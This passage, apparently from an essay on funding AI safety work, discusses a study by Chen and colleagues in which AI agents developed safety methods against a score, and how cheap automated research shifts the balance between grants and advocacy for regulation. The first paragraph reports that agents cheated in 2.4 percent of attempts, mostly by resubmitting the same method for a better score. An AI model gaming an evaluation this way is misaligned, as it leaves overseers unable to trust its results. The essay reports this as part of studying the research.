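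The contest favoured the agents because they could try a method, see its score and improve it, while each person submitted an idea without testing it. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it. Chen and colleagues treat the study as evidence that agents can produce promising methods for people to refine. They also caught agents cheating in 2.4 percent of attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try for a better score.

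Even so, the study suggests that some safety research is about to become much cheaper. At first, this favours research grants, because each dollar buys more. But cheap research can also quickly take a field from underfunded to well funded. In the example with an even chance of regulation, advocacy then has to raise that chance by only 0.8 points, down from 4.7. Developers may also do this work themselves once it costs little, leaving less for donors to add.

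However, the agents need a score to improve against, and many of the most worrying failures have none. Some problems may appear only in more capable systems, or after an agent has worked for days. Chen and colleagues warn that safety could therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, which are easier to measure. Research on these problems may stay scarce even while routine fixes become almost free, so a funder should budget for the two separately. Better tests would give automated researchers a score to work with. Regulators need such tests too, so a grant to develop them could raise the value of both research and regulation.
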